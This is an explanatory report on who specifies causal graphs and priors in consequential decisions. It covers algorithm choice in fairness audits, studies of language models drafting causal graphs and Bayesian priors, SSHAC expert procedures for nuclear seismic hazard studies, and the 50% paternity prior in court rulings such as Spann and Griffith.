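The choice of algorithm can change what a fairness review finds. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran the PC, GES and FCI algorithms on UCI Adult, a public dataset that researchers often use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They looked for directed paths to salary from race, sex, age and marital status.

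PC drew a direct arrow from sex to salary, plus several indirect paths through variables such as marital status and weekly hours. GES drew far fewer arrows. It kept the direct one from sex to salary but had no directed path from race to salary. FCI left most links unresolved, and of the four traits, only marital status had a fully directed path to salary.

Zanna and colleagues argue that the evidence shows only that GES found no path from race to salary among these variables. A reviewer who had run only GES might instead report that race does not affect salary. The dataset does not record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so no algorithm could have drawn arrows from them.

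The researchers propose a principle they call causal humility, which has four requirements:

- Analysts disclose the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion.
- Others can challenge the conclusion when defensible alternative graphs disagree.
- "Unresolved" counts as a legitimate finding.
- The strength of a claim, and of any action based on it, stays in proportion to the evidence.

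To put this into practice, they designed a six-field form called a Causal Card. The last column below condenses their example.

| Field | What it records | Entry for the income data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context and fairness claim | The setting, the people affected and the exact claim | Whether any of the four traits has an identifiable causal pathway to salary |
| Causal representation | The graphs considered and where they came from | Graphs from PC, GES and FCI |
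| Consequential assumptions and omissions | Choices and gaps that could change the reading | No direct data on discrimination or inherited wealth |
| Stability and contestability | Whether the finding survives other plausible choices | Sex has a directed path under PC and GES but not FCI |
| Epistemic status | Stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved | Assumption-sensitive or unresolved |
| Governance response | What the institution does in view of the uncertainty and the stakes | No categorical claim about discrimination from any single graph |

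The status applies to one claim, not to a whole graph, because one arrow in a graph can be well supported and another poorly supported. The card also separates the technical finding from the institution's decision. Analysts can show that a finding is stable, but that does not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the institution goes ahead despite uncertainty, the finding remains as uncertain as before. DWP's decision to keep its advances model running while planning to retrain it was an institutional decision, as is any ruling that a pathway is admissible.

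The income example is a demonstration and does not validate any real audit. The researchers don't claim that the three graphs are equally credible, and they haven't tested whether Causal Cards change what institutions decide. They also offer no general rule for choosing which alternative graphs to compare. Without such a rule, an institution that wanted to avoid a finding of discrimination could add FCI, which commits to fewer arrows than the other two, to the comparison and report the result as unresolved.

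### Asking a language model for arrows

The PC algorithm would draw the same graph if someone renamed "sex" and "salary" as "column 1" and "column 2". Language models rely on the variable names and can draft a graph without any data.

CausalChat, built by Zhang and colleagues, prompts GPT-4 to rate a possible causal arrow between two variables, A and B, on a scale of 1 to 4. It uses ten different wordings, such as whether higher A causes lower B. Further prompts request common causes of A and B, variables that lie between them, and other causes that nobody has measured. The analyst then edits the graph. Other researchers add a second language model as a critic. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025), the critic suggested common causes missing from the dataset.

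For a hospital study, *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to draft a separate graph for each patient, with 14 variables and 21 arrows on average. The researchers required quotations from the patient's chart so that people could check the reasoning. They also wrote the prompts to keep the graphs small because each extra variable raised the processing cost, so their budget influenced which causes a graph could include.

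### Recalling graphs and working them out

Early tests made language models look better at drafting causal graphs than they were. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 the names and variables of well-known test graphs and asked it for the arrows. GPT-4 reproduced three small graphs perfectly, which suggests that it had memorised them. It scored zero on the same test with four newer graphs, published after its training data ended.

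The researchers then used a more careful method that builds the graph step by step. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of proposed arrows that are right) and recall (the share of true arrows found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The language model scored 0.93 on Asia, an old graph about lung disease, but only about 0.55 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. The table gives F1 scores for the four new graphs on data with non-linear relationships.

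| Graph | PC | FCI | GES | Language model | PC with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, respiratory (11 variables) | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's (11 variables) | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays (11 variables) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Covid-19, complications (63 variables) | 0.04 | 0.03 | not run | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Combining the two sources worked best, although no method worked on the largest graph. The Alzheimer's graph used as the standard of truth is also debatable. Five experts drew it, and an arrow needed the support of only two, so some of the language model's "errors" may be arrows that an expert would defend.

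Newer models still make many mistakes on unfamiliar systems. In *CausaLab* (2026), GPT-5-mini's F1 score fell from 0.89 on new graphs with three variables to 0.52 on graphs with seven. In the hardest invented worlds of *LUCA* (2026), Claude Opus proposed 34 arrows on average where about 12 existed, and only 27% of its arrows were right. Stronger models released since then may do better.

*DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model's draft with statistical tests, tested whether its good results came from memory by asking the model to complete sentences from the papers that had introduced the test graphs and to identify the datasets. The model failed at both. This is limited evidence against memorization, because a model could have learned the causal relationships without being able to quote the papers or identify the datasets.

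For the benefits office, recall is useful for well-documented relationships, such as the effect of irregular work on income. It is less useful for local facts, such as how long the office's payroll feed takes to update. A caseworker may know that, but it probably isn't in any published text.

### Asking for a prior

Language models can also supply the probabilities. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, asked several of them to fill in the tables of 80 published Bayesian networks. They then combined each answer with data:

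estimate = (α × q + c) ÷ (α + n)

Here q is the language model's probability, c is the number of cases with the outcome among n observed cases, and α is the number of imaginary cases that the model's answer counts for.

Suppose a language model puts the fraud rate at 6%, and the office finds 2 frauds in a random sample of 100 claims. The weight α is the number of claims the model's figure counts as. If α is 50, the estimated rate is 3.3%, and if α is 500, it is 5.3%. The office uses this rate as its prior and refers every claim with a mismatch once the prior exceeds about 5.1%, so whoever picks α can decide whether those claimants face an investigation.

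*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on what α should be. The study asked six models to estimate 178 statistics about jobs, company finance and health. The models' priors were worth about five observations, which favours an α far below 500. In most comparisons, combining these priors with data still gave better estimates than starting from a nearly flat prior.

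Nafar and colleagues also found that priors from GPT-4o helped, mostly when there were between 3 and 30 observations. With 10,000 observations, the data alone did best. The baseline they compared against was easy to beat because it gave every outcome equal probability, which for fraud would mean a prior of 50%. They could not rule out that the published networks were in the models' training data.

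In a harder test, Zou and Liu (2026, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*) asked language models how strongly each feature influences an outcome, used the answers as priors in small regressions, and compared the predictions with those of the best conventional method. On 18 outside problems with 20 training cases each, the language model's priors reduced the error by 2% to 7% on six, made little difference on eight, and increased the error by 9% to 57% on four. Two of those four were synthetic datasets with misleading descriptions, but the losses were still much larger than the gains. Most of these experiments used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

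The same study shows that the priors are not just recalled data. Gemini's priors reduced the error by 5.8% when predicting prices for New York house sales made after its training, though the advantage was gone with 100 training cases. On three problems built from formulas that the prompts did not reveal, the model got the direction of every real effect right and gave irrelevant variables an effect of zero, but it got the sizes of the effects wrong. A language model may therefore be more useful for suggesting the direction of an effect than its size.

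Language models' estimates are also overconfident. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, and more reasoning did not consistently help. On one set of American health statistics, the models' median answer was 18% when the true median was 40%. The researchers were able to widen the ranges to roughly the right coverage by testing the models on questions with known answers, much as Cooke's method tests human experts with seed questions. This correction requires known answers to questions similar to the real one, which an office with little data may not have.

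It is also safer to leave the updating to ordinary software. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models without a reasoning step did not apply Bayes' rule accurately, and that some of their probabilities contradicted one another.

### Twenty answers that share an error

Zou and Liu found that asking several language models and averaging their answers does very little to improve a doubtful prior. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings of the prompt and models from two companies, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one.

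The arithmetic shows why. If K equally reliable answers have errors with correlation ρ, the typical error of their average, relative to that of one answer, is:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ K)

Twenty independent answers would cut the error by 78%, but twenty answers with a correlation of 0.95 cut it by about 2%. An analyst who treats the correlated answers as independent ends up with a narrow range around a wrong number.

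Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report each feature's overall association with the outcome, while Zou and Liu wanted its effect with the other features held fixed. In the benefits office, women do more irregular work and so have more mismatches. A language model asked how being a woman affects mismatches at a given work pattern might report the overall difference between women and men. The office would then count the effect of irregular work twice, once directly and once as part of the effect of sex.

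Human experts also share errors, but perhaps fewer. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared language models with specialists in reading research on microbes and cancer. The models tended to identify the same limitations as each other, while the specialists raised different and complementary ones. However, a single model's answer to a long question usually covered most of the key points three specialists made between them.

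That breadth is a good argument for automated drafting. Nafar and colleagues give another: experts are scarce, and someone has to vet them and combine their opinions. Automated drafts are also easier to repeat. Zou and Liu published every prompt and response, so anyone can check how they got from an answer to a prior. Interviews with experts rarely leave such a complete record.

However, a complete record of the answers does not show where they came from. A quotation from a patient's chart can support a fact about the patient, but a causal claim may rest on training text that nobody can trace. Zou and Liu warn that such text can carry historical discrimination into a prior, and that comparing the prior with the data may not reveal it. The two will agree if past investigators targeted one group and the training text repeats the same stereotype.

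### Editing instead of authoring

Most proposals keep a human expert in charge of the final graph. But when the expert starts from a draft, an arrow stays unless someone objects to it, whereas someone has to propose each arrow in a graph drawn from scratch.

In *LUCA*, Claude Opus proposed 34 arrows, of which about 9 were right and 25 were wrong, and it missed about 3 real ones. If an expert deleted four out of every five wrong arrows and kept all the right ones, about 5 of the remaining 14 would still be wrong, and the missing arrows would stay missing unless the expert thought of them.

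Experts may also approve causal links because they sound reasonable. In *InsightFlow* (2026), a language model drew causal graphs of 46 therapy sessions. By one measure of overall structure, its graphs were about as close to those of two human annotators as the annotators' graphs were to each other. But the model drew more links than the annotators did between the same number of variables, and experts generally found the extra links plausible. The comparison does not show whether the annotators missed real links or the experts were too generous.

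Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, gives some reason to suspect that people judge machine-drafted graphs too generously. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one study found that people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards the ones it suggested. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when specialists did tasks from their own jobs. Caseworkers may therefore be fairly good at catching a wrong arrow in a causal graph about claimants, though drawing such graphs is not part of their usual work.

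Editing also makes it harder to tell who the specifier is. The expert who signs off the graph is officially the specifier, but whoever wrote the prompt chose the variables, and whoever set α decided how far to trust the language model. The combined method that Srivastava and colleagues tested involves another such choice, because it keeps any link the language model proposes, even if PC's tests find the two variables independent. This rule improved the scores, but it also means that the data cannot be used to remove a link from the draft. Whoever adopts the rule makes a decision about every arrow in the graph, possibly without knowing anything about benefits.

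*Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Björkman, Loría and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that starts from the data and asks an expert about the arrow for which an answer should be most informative. The expert can require the arrow, forbid it or give a probability. This saves the expert's time and avoids presenting a finished draft, but the software chooses the questions, and any arrow it never asks about depends on the data and the algorithm's assumptions. The researchers tested the method with a simulated expert, so they could not observe how real experts would respond.

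The benefits office could measure how much a draft sways its experts by recording their views on the most important arrows before showing them the draft. This would also have helped the casualty-triage team. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes a measure of automation bias that counts how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement. To use this measure, the office would also need to know the right answer for some of the arrows, perhaps from a trial in which it changed the reporting rules.

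## Panels and peer reviewers in earthquake risk studies for nuclear plants

Experts and software can both produce rival graphs and priors, so somebody has to choose among them and somebody else has to check the choice. For earthquake studies at nuclear plants, written guidelines assign both jobs. The seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) set out the procedure in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the version now in use, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, in 2018. It covers studies of earthquakes and other natural hazards, not automated decisions about people, and even for nuclear plants it is guidance, not law.

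A hazard study estimates how often, in an average year, shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. It uses one model of where earthquakes start, how large they are and how often they happen, and another of how the shaking changes on its way to the site. Much like the fraud rate in the benefits office, the earthquake rates are uncertain even with the available data, and the conclusion can depend on which figure the analysts choose.

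### Two studies of the same plants

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, each estimated the earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. According to the *Introduction* to the National Research Council's 1997 review of the SSHAC report, the two teams worked from the same or similar data and ranked the plants in roughly the same order. But Livermore's estimates were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

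Livermore first traced the gap between the teams' results to three technical choices: the smallest earthquake each team counted, the models of ground motion, and a correction for local site conditions. These choices explained why the results differed, but not why competent specialists had chosen such different inputs. Livermore later concluded that the teams had elicited their experts' judgements in different ways. Once researchers allowed for that, the results differed only by small factors.

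Budnitz and colleagues concluded that hazard studies in general differ because of "procedural rather than technical differences". The evidence for this broad claim was thin. The National Research Council had asked the committee to document what it learned from earlier studies, and the final report cited only these two. Still, the episode shows how much the elicitation method can matter. Two consultancies working for the benefits office could likewise estimate fraud rates on opposite sides of 5.1%, the prior above which the office refers every claim with a mismatch.

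### Weights on a logic tree

SSHAC studies keep rival models in a logic tree instead of requiring experts to settle on one. The tree has a node for each uncertain question and a branch for each answer the team considers defensible. The team gives every branch a weight, and the weights at each node add up to 1.

Suppose that a team cannot tell whether a fault near a plant is still active. If it is inactive, damaging shaking has a yearly probability of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If it is active, the probability is 0.001. The team gives the inactive branch a weight of 0.7 and the active branch 0.3:

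mean hazard = (0.7 × 0.0001) + (0.3 × 0.001) = 0.00037

The mean is about 1 in 2,700 a year. The active branch has less than a third of the weight but supplies 81% of the mean. The median is 1 in 10,000 a year, because most of the weight lies on the inactive branch. The NRC therefore asks for the mean along with the median and other percentiles, so that readers can see how much the branches differ.

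The same arithmetic explains why NRC tells teams to leave out models they consider indefensible and to record their reasons. A team might give such a model a token weight to look open-minded. If that model's yearly probability were 0.01, a weight of just 1% would add 0.0001 to the mean, more than the favoured branch contributes.

Logic trees grow quickly, since two questions with two answers each make four paths and twenty make more than a million. Each path is weighted by the product of the weights on its branches. PEGASOS, a study of four Swiss nuclear plants, ended with 10²⁶ combinations. A large tree can still cover a narrow range of results, because several published models may predict much the same shaking. Analysts can shorten the calculation by pruning branches that seem to have little influence, but the NRC discourages this. Branches that look unimportant separately may matter in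 combination, and the pruned model may no longer fully represent the experts' judgments.

### Advocates, evaluators and reviewers

The procedure separates people who argue for a model from people who decide how much weight it gets.

| Role | Task | Outside the role |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays for the study and specifies what it must deliver | Intervening in the technical work |
| Technical integrators | Assess the evidence, build the tree and set the weights | Advocating their own models |
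| Resource experts | Explain a dataset and its limitations | Interpreting it for the hazard estimate |
| Proponent experts | Argue for a model and defend it under questioning | Setting weights |
| Participatory peer review panel | Checks the reasoning and the procedure throughout the study | Making the technical assessments |

In a small field, the person best able to judge a model may be the one who invented it. The NRC allows an integrator to act as a proponent for part of a workshop, provided that everyone present knows about the switch and the integrator returns to being impartial afterward. Some experts in this position have pointed out weaknesses in their own models or proposed dropping them. If an integrator keeps taking sides, the team's leader must address it, by removing that person if necessary. Under the same rule, a fraud investigator who designed the benefits office's mismatch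 check could explain and defend it, and colleagues could then decide how far to rely on it.

The integrators set the assumptions, and the panel members review them. Panel members do not have to agree with the model; the NRC tells them to judge whether the integrators have justified it. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers.

The peer reviewers' independence has limits. The sponsor appoints the project manager, who picks the review panel's chair. The manager and chair then choose the other members. For a nuclear plant, the sponsor will also use the study in its own licence application or safety case. The NRC acknowledges that the reviewers and integrators will probably know each other and may be working together on other projects. It asks for openness about conflicts of interest but does not automatically exclude people who have them.

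The sponsor owns the finished model as property, while the integrators have what NRC calls "intellectual ownership" of it. Each integrator must understand and endorse the whole model, including parts that a colleague drafted, and the team must justify every branch and weight in writing. Proponents are responsible only for what they present. By contrast, no one has been publicly identified as having specified DWP's advances model.

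### From the first workshop to the closure letter

A full study has an evaluation phase, in which the integrators examine existing data and models, and an integration phase, in which they build their own. It includes at least three workshops, each usually lasting three to five days.

The first workshop identifies the questions that most affect the result and the data that could help answer them. Analysts run trial calculations beforehand, but NRC recommends showing the results only as ratios to a base case. Experts can then see which uncertainties matter without seeing the calculated hazard, which might tempt them to steer towards an expected answer. The benefits office could do the same by telling its panel that one assumption changes referrals twice as much as another, without giving the number of referrals.

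At the second workshop, proponents of rival models present their cases and answer questions from the integrators. If a proponent cannot attend, the team's leader must make sure the missing view is heard. The review panel mostly listens during the first two workshops, but it can raise concerns at the end of each day. It sends written comments after every workshop, and the integrators reply in writing.

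The integrators build most of the model in closed meetings between workshops, where one or two panel members may observe. At the third workshop, they present a preliminary tree and calculations showing which branches have the most influence, and the panel can question them directly. NRC advises the team not to write up the preliminary model in detail, because experts who have worked hard to document an early version may be reluctant to change it.

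After revising the tree, the integrators brief the panel and record the final branches and weights in a hazard input document. The document gives the analyst everything needed to run the calculation, but leaves out the arguments behind the numbers. The integrators then draft the report, and the panel comments on it. The panel then writes a closure letter stating whether the study followed the procedure, whether the model captures the range of defensible views, and whether the documentation is adequate. The regulator can still reject the study or accept it with exceptions.

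Reviewing a study while it is under way lets the team fix mistakes early. If reviewers find a serious omission only at the end, the team may have to repeat almost everything. But reviewers who help shape a study may find it harder to criticise later. The National Research Council faced this problem when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked it to give SSHAC feedback on drafts. The Council agreed only to "arms-length" contact, to protect the objectivity of its review.

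### Four levels of effort

The sponsor chooses one of four levels, preferably after consulting the regulator. The choice depends on how dangerous a failure would be, how uncertain and disputed the science is, how concerned the public is, and how much time and money the sponsor has.

| Level | People building the model | Reviewers | Contact with outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | About 2 | Little or none |
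| 2 | A small team | 2 or more | Individual conversations |
| 3 | 5 or more in each team | About 4 to 7 | At least three workshops |
| 4 | 5 to 10 experts, or 4 to 6 small teams, on each subject | About 4 to 7 | At least three workshops |

Level 3 teams build one tree together for each subject, such as earthquake sources. At Level 4, each expert or small team builds a separate tree, and a facilitator combines them. The facilitator usually weights the trees equally rather than using Cooke's method, which bases weights on how experts answer test questions. The NRC treats Levels 3 and 4 as giving the same assurance. Time and cost increase most between Levels 2 and 3.

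Even Level 1 requires defined roles, a documented evaluation of the evidence and continuing review by more than one person. The NRC says that many, if not most, seismic hazard studies would not qualify at any level. But after the Fukushima disaster, the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to reassess their earthquake hazards, and by 2018 every plant had a Level 3 study to draw on.

### Confidence without a test

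Studies at every level aim to capture the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. NRC states that "there is no quantitative test" to prove that a study has captured them. Confidence comes from following the procedure and from the panel's endorsement.

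The original aim was even harder to verify: to represent the views that the wider technical community would hold if all its members had seen the same data and joined the same discussions. The National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions* expressed doubt that experts could assess the views of a whole community on every relevant issue. Twelve years later, *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) reported that experience had still not produced an agreed measure of success. Under the 2018 wording, the integrators no longer have to imagine a fully informed community, but they must now decide which interpretations are defensible.

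Partial tests of a study's results are possible, even though, as NRC argues, nobody would need the study if a conclusive test existed. One partial test is to ask the experts questions with known answers, which could at least reveal overconfidence. None of the thirteen essential steps that NRC lists for Level 3 and 4 studies includes this. Another test is to give two separate teams the same evidence, since Hanks and colleagues explain that a Level 3 study should reach a similar result even with a different team of integrators. This would roughly double the cost of model-building, and agreement would not prove that either team was right, because specialists who share training and literature can share errors, as the language models in Zou and Liu's experiments did.

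The panel's endorsement is therefore better evidence that the process was careful than that the result is accurate. The panel can find that a team ignored a dataset or gave no reason for a weight, but it cannot show that a weight of 0.3 should have been 0.5. NRC says that judging weights in detail is not the panel's job.

### Changing a finished study

A study reflects what people knew when they made it. To decide whether it needs updating, NRC recommends first carrying out a small Level 1 study with the latest information, then comparing it with the existing one on six points:

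- the data, models and methods available
- the inputs to the calculation
- the mean hazard
- the technical reasons behind the inputs
- the shaking that the plant's design allows for
- the resulting risk, compared with safety targets

A study may need updating even if its hazard estimate has barely changed, because the reasons behind the estimate may no longer hold. The comparison leads to one of five outcomes.

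| Outcome | When it applies | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Many parts have changed, or the changes are serious | New study at Level 3 or 4 |
| Revise | New information affects only some parts | Level 2 or 3, limited to those parts |
| Refine | A regional study needs details for one site | Level 2 or 3 |
| Correct | The documentation contains a non-technical error | No SSHAC study, but an open record of the correction |
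| No update | The study still captures the range of defensible views | Continued use |

The NRC gives no numerical rule for how large a change must be, so these decisions also rest on judgement. The small study at least provides a record of that judgement and has its own reviewers. The US Department of Energy requires staff at its own nuclear facilities to reconsider natural-hazard assessments at least every ten years.

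HMRC had no comparable step when it moved the payroll check to the end of its travel-data process. Under rules like NRC's, staff would have had to ask whether the move changed an input to the model. Comparing a small number of cases with and without the early check could have shown the likely effect before the full rollout.

### Four years and 21 experts

The largest studies have been slow. Hanks and colleagues report that PEGASOS and a study of Yucca Mountain, the planned nuclear waste repository in Nevada, each took four years. Both were Level 4 studies. PEGASOS had 21 evaluating experts: four teams of three for earthquake sources, five individuals for ground motion and four for the effects of local soil and rock. Yucca Mountain had 25. These figures exclude facilitators, reviewers, analysts and visiting experts. The Swiss regulator had required Level 4 for PEGASOS, so the plants' owners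 could not choose a cheaper study.

The National Research Council liked the idea of a facilitator who guides discussion among experts, and it praised the committee's workshops on ground motion. But it expected the full version to be too expensive for almost anything except major critical facilities, and it considered simpler methods appropriate elsewhere. It also found some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data warranted. It wanted readers to treat the formulas for pooling experts' opinions as examples, and suggested that combining the opinions by judgement might be at least as valid.

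Later assessments of the procedure come largely from people who helped to create or apply it. David Boore and Kevin Coppersmith sat on the original committee and co-wrote the 2009 review, and Coppersmith also helped to write the 2018 guidelines. Thomas Hanks, the review's lead author, had served on the National Research Council's panel and been its observer at SSHAC meetings. They know the procedure well, but their favourable view of it is not independent evidence that it works.

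A few decades of earthquakes provide little evidence about whether a risk study is accurate. Suppose that studies of 100 sites each estimate the yearly probability of some level of shaking at 1 in 10,000. The expected number of such events across all the sites over ten years is then 0.1. If the true probability were five times higher, and the sites were independent, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing none, so a decade without such an event would be weak evidence that the studies were right.

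Analysts can also check these studies against geology and physics. Careful elicitation at Yucca Mountain had not settled how far analysts could extend the model. When they extended the study to events with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million, they calculated extremely strong shaking. PEGASOS set maximum ground motions in response. The US Department of Energy funded a five-year programme on the physical limits of shaking and on fragile geological structures, whose survival can be evidence that very strong shaking has not occurred.

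### What a benefits office could borrow

Much of the procedure is cheap enough to use for a benefits or credit model. At Level 1, about two people build the model and two others review it from the start. A benefits office could also separate advocates from evaluators, record why it rejected alternatives, freeze the agreed assumptions in a short document and require a signed letter from the reviewers. Large workshops and separate elicitation meetings with every expert would be harder to justify, except perhaps for a national system that affects millions of people.

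A four-year study would also be too slow for a benefits model. Earthquake rates change little between studies, but a new payroll feed or a change in the benefit rules can make a fraud model's assumptions outdated within months. The small re-evaluation is therefore one of the most useful parts to copy, if the office repeats it more often than every ten years.

The office should rely less on procedure than a nuclear plant has to, because it can test its prior on the fraud rate. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 20 fraudulent ones if the rate were 2% and about 100 if it were 10%, so fully investigating the sample would easily distinguish the two rates. The investigations would not show whether every arrow in the causal graph is correct, so a panel would still be useful for judging the remaining arrows.

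A logic tree also has different consequences when the decisions concern people. If the office gives a 2% prior a weight of 0.7 and a 10% prior a weight of 0.3, the average prior is 4.4%, and the office refers nobody for a mismatch alone. If it raises the second weight to 0.4, the average rises to 5.2%, and every claimant with a mismatch is investigated. Giving more weight to a pessimistic branch may lead to stronger buildings and higher costs at a nuclear plant, but in the benefits office much of the harm falls on honest claimants.

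Those claimants have no obvious place in the SSHAC procedure. The NRC encourages projects to let interested groups observe workshops and speak at the end of each day, but observers do not help set the weights. Claimants and their advisers could contribute as resource experts, since they know how pay and reporting work in practice. An objection that a pathway is not admissible, however, is outside a technical panel's remit.

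## Who supplies the prior in court

In a trial, the experts who understand the scientific evidence usually know little about the rest of the case, while the judge or jurors who hear all of it usually lack scientific training. Many forensic scientists therefore favour dividing the work according to Bayes' rule. The expert gives the likelihood ratio for the scientific evidence, and the judge or jury supplies the prior from the other evidence, such as alibis and eyewitness testimony. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended this style of reporting in a 2015 guideline.

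The likelihood ratio still depends on which rival hypothesis someone picks. In *Griffith v. State* (Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, 1998), a paternity expert gave a ratio of 14,961 if the alternative father was a random man of the defendant's race. If the alternative was a close relative, such as a brother, the ratio was 64.

### A built-in prior of 50%

Paternity laboratories have long reported a probability of paternity as well as a likelihood ratio. Calculating that probability requires a prior, and by convention they use 50%. The American Medical Association and the American Bar Association's family law section accepted this figure in joint guidelines in 1976, calling it a "useful working hypothesis" but acknowledging that it would not match the facts of most disputed cases.

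The convention caused trouble when prosecutors brought it into criminal trials. In *State v. Spann* (1993), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered the case against Joseph Spann, a jail officer accused of having sex with an inmate. Consent was no defence, and the inmate had become pregnant in custody, so proof that Spann was the father would prove the crime. After testing blood and tissue, the prosecution's expert told the jury that the probability of paternity was 96.55%, or "very likely". She called her 50% prior neutral and the result purely objective. But she knew nothing about the rest of the case and, as the defence pointed out, would have reported 96.55% even if Spann had been abroad when the child was conceived.

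Anyone who knows that the convention is a prior of 50% can recalculate the probability with a different prior. A prior of 50% means prior odds of 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, which here is 0.9655 ÷ 0.0345, or about 28. A prior of 10% gives posterior odds of 28 to 9, a probability of 76%, and a prior of 1% gives 28 to 99, or 22%.

The expert's figures were also inconsistent. She testified that only 1% of the relevant men could have been the father, which by the court's arithmetic would give a ratio of 100 and a probability of 99.01%. The judges worked out that she must have used 3.57% instead, and she never explained why.

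### What jurors need to hear

The Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed that Spann's conviction could not stand, because the jurors could not have known what to do if their own prior was not 50%. They might have assumed, for example, that halving the prior would halve the probability of paternity, but a prior of 25% still gives about 90%. The court said that jurors must form their own prior from the non-scientific evidence, and that the expert must explain what the probability of paternity would be for a range of priors, such as 10% to 90%.

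The judges also gave non-binding advice. They thought an expert should never give a single probability of paternity as a personal opinion or add a label such as "very likely". Jurors should learn that the formula can turn a low prior into a very high posterior. Someone qualified in mathematics should explain it, which might mean calling a second witness. The judges left open whether criminal courts should admit such calculations at all. One doubt was whether a formula designed for statistical probabilities gives reliable results when the prior is only the strength of a juror's belief.

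The conventional 50% prior may have helped Spann, because the judges found it "almost inconceivable" that the jury would have chosen a lower one, given the other evidence. They still sent the case back for a new trial.

Lawyers can bring in a prior without noticing. The opinion describes two common fallacies, using a blood type that 1% of people share. A prosecutor argues that there is only a 1% chance of a match if the defendant is not the father, so there is a 99% chance that he is. A defence lawyer replies that in a city of a million people, 5,000 men have this blood type, so the odds are 4,999 to 1 against. With a likelihood ratio of 100, the prosecutor's argument amounts to a prior of about 50% and the defence lawyer's to a prior of 1 in 500,000, but neither lawyer has given a reason for the prior.

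### Does the presumption of innocence mean zero?

Some courts rejected the 50% prior on principle. In *State v. Hartman* (1988), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the probability of paternity assumes that the man and the mother had sex, so prosecutors cannot use it to prove that they did. The New Jersey judges disagreed, since a 50% prior would also fit a case with two equally likely suspects, only one of whom had had sex with the mother.

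In *State v. Skipper* (1994), the Connecticut Supreme Court found the prior inconsistent with the presumption of innocence. It reasoned that the presumption would mean a prior of zero, and Bayes' rule would then give a posterior of zero whatever the DNA showed. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas replied in *Griffith* that a prior of zero means guilt is impossible, which the presumption does not require.

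The Texas judges were right to rule out a prior of zero, because a juror who started there could never convict anyone, however strong the evidence. But that does not establish a prior of 50%. Their main support for that figure was the expert's testimony that it is neutral because the tested man "either is or is not the father". By the same reasoning, the invented benefits office could set its prior at 50% because a claim either is or is not fraudulent. A mismatch with a likelihood ratio of 8 would then give an 89% probability of fraud, although only 2% of claims are fraudulent.

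The facts of *Griffith* suggest other priors. A woman with a severe intellectual disability had become pregnant at a state institution, and police identified five male care workers with access to her. DNA tests excluded all but Russell Griffith. If each of the five men was considered equally likely to be the father before the tests, the prior would be 20%. It would be lower if it allowed for the male residents whom the institution had first suspected. With a likelihood ratio of 14,961, a prior of 20% still gives a 99.97% probability of paternity. The jury also heard that a prior of 1% would give more than 99%.

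One of the three judges, Brian Quinn, upheld the conviction but thought the statistic too misleading to admit. Quinn wrote that presuming someone innocent does not mean presuming there is a chance he did it. Like the Connecticut court, he mistakenly equated the presumption of innocence with a prior probability of zero, but he had a good point about how "neutral" might sound to a jury when it means starting a criminal trial from an even chance of guilt, which is unusual.

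### A prior with "no effect"

Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal followed *Griffith* in *Randolph Thomas v. State of Florida* (2025), treating its ruling as the first in Florida on the question and noting that courts in Kentucky and Illinois had accepted the 50% prior. A jury had convicted Thomas of sexual battery against his girlfriend's daughter, whose child matched him at all 15 genetic markers tested. The expert gave a likelihood ratio of 287 million and a probability of paternity above 99.9999996%. He told the jury that dividing 50% by 50% gives one, so the prior "has no effect whatsoever on the posterior probability".

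That is true only in the sense that multiplying by prior odds of one changes nothing. Different prior odds would change the answer, as the table shows.

| Prior | *Spann*, ratio 28 | *Griffith*, ratio 14,961 | *Thomas*, ratio 287 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.6% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 76% | 99.94% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 22% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
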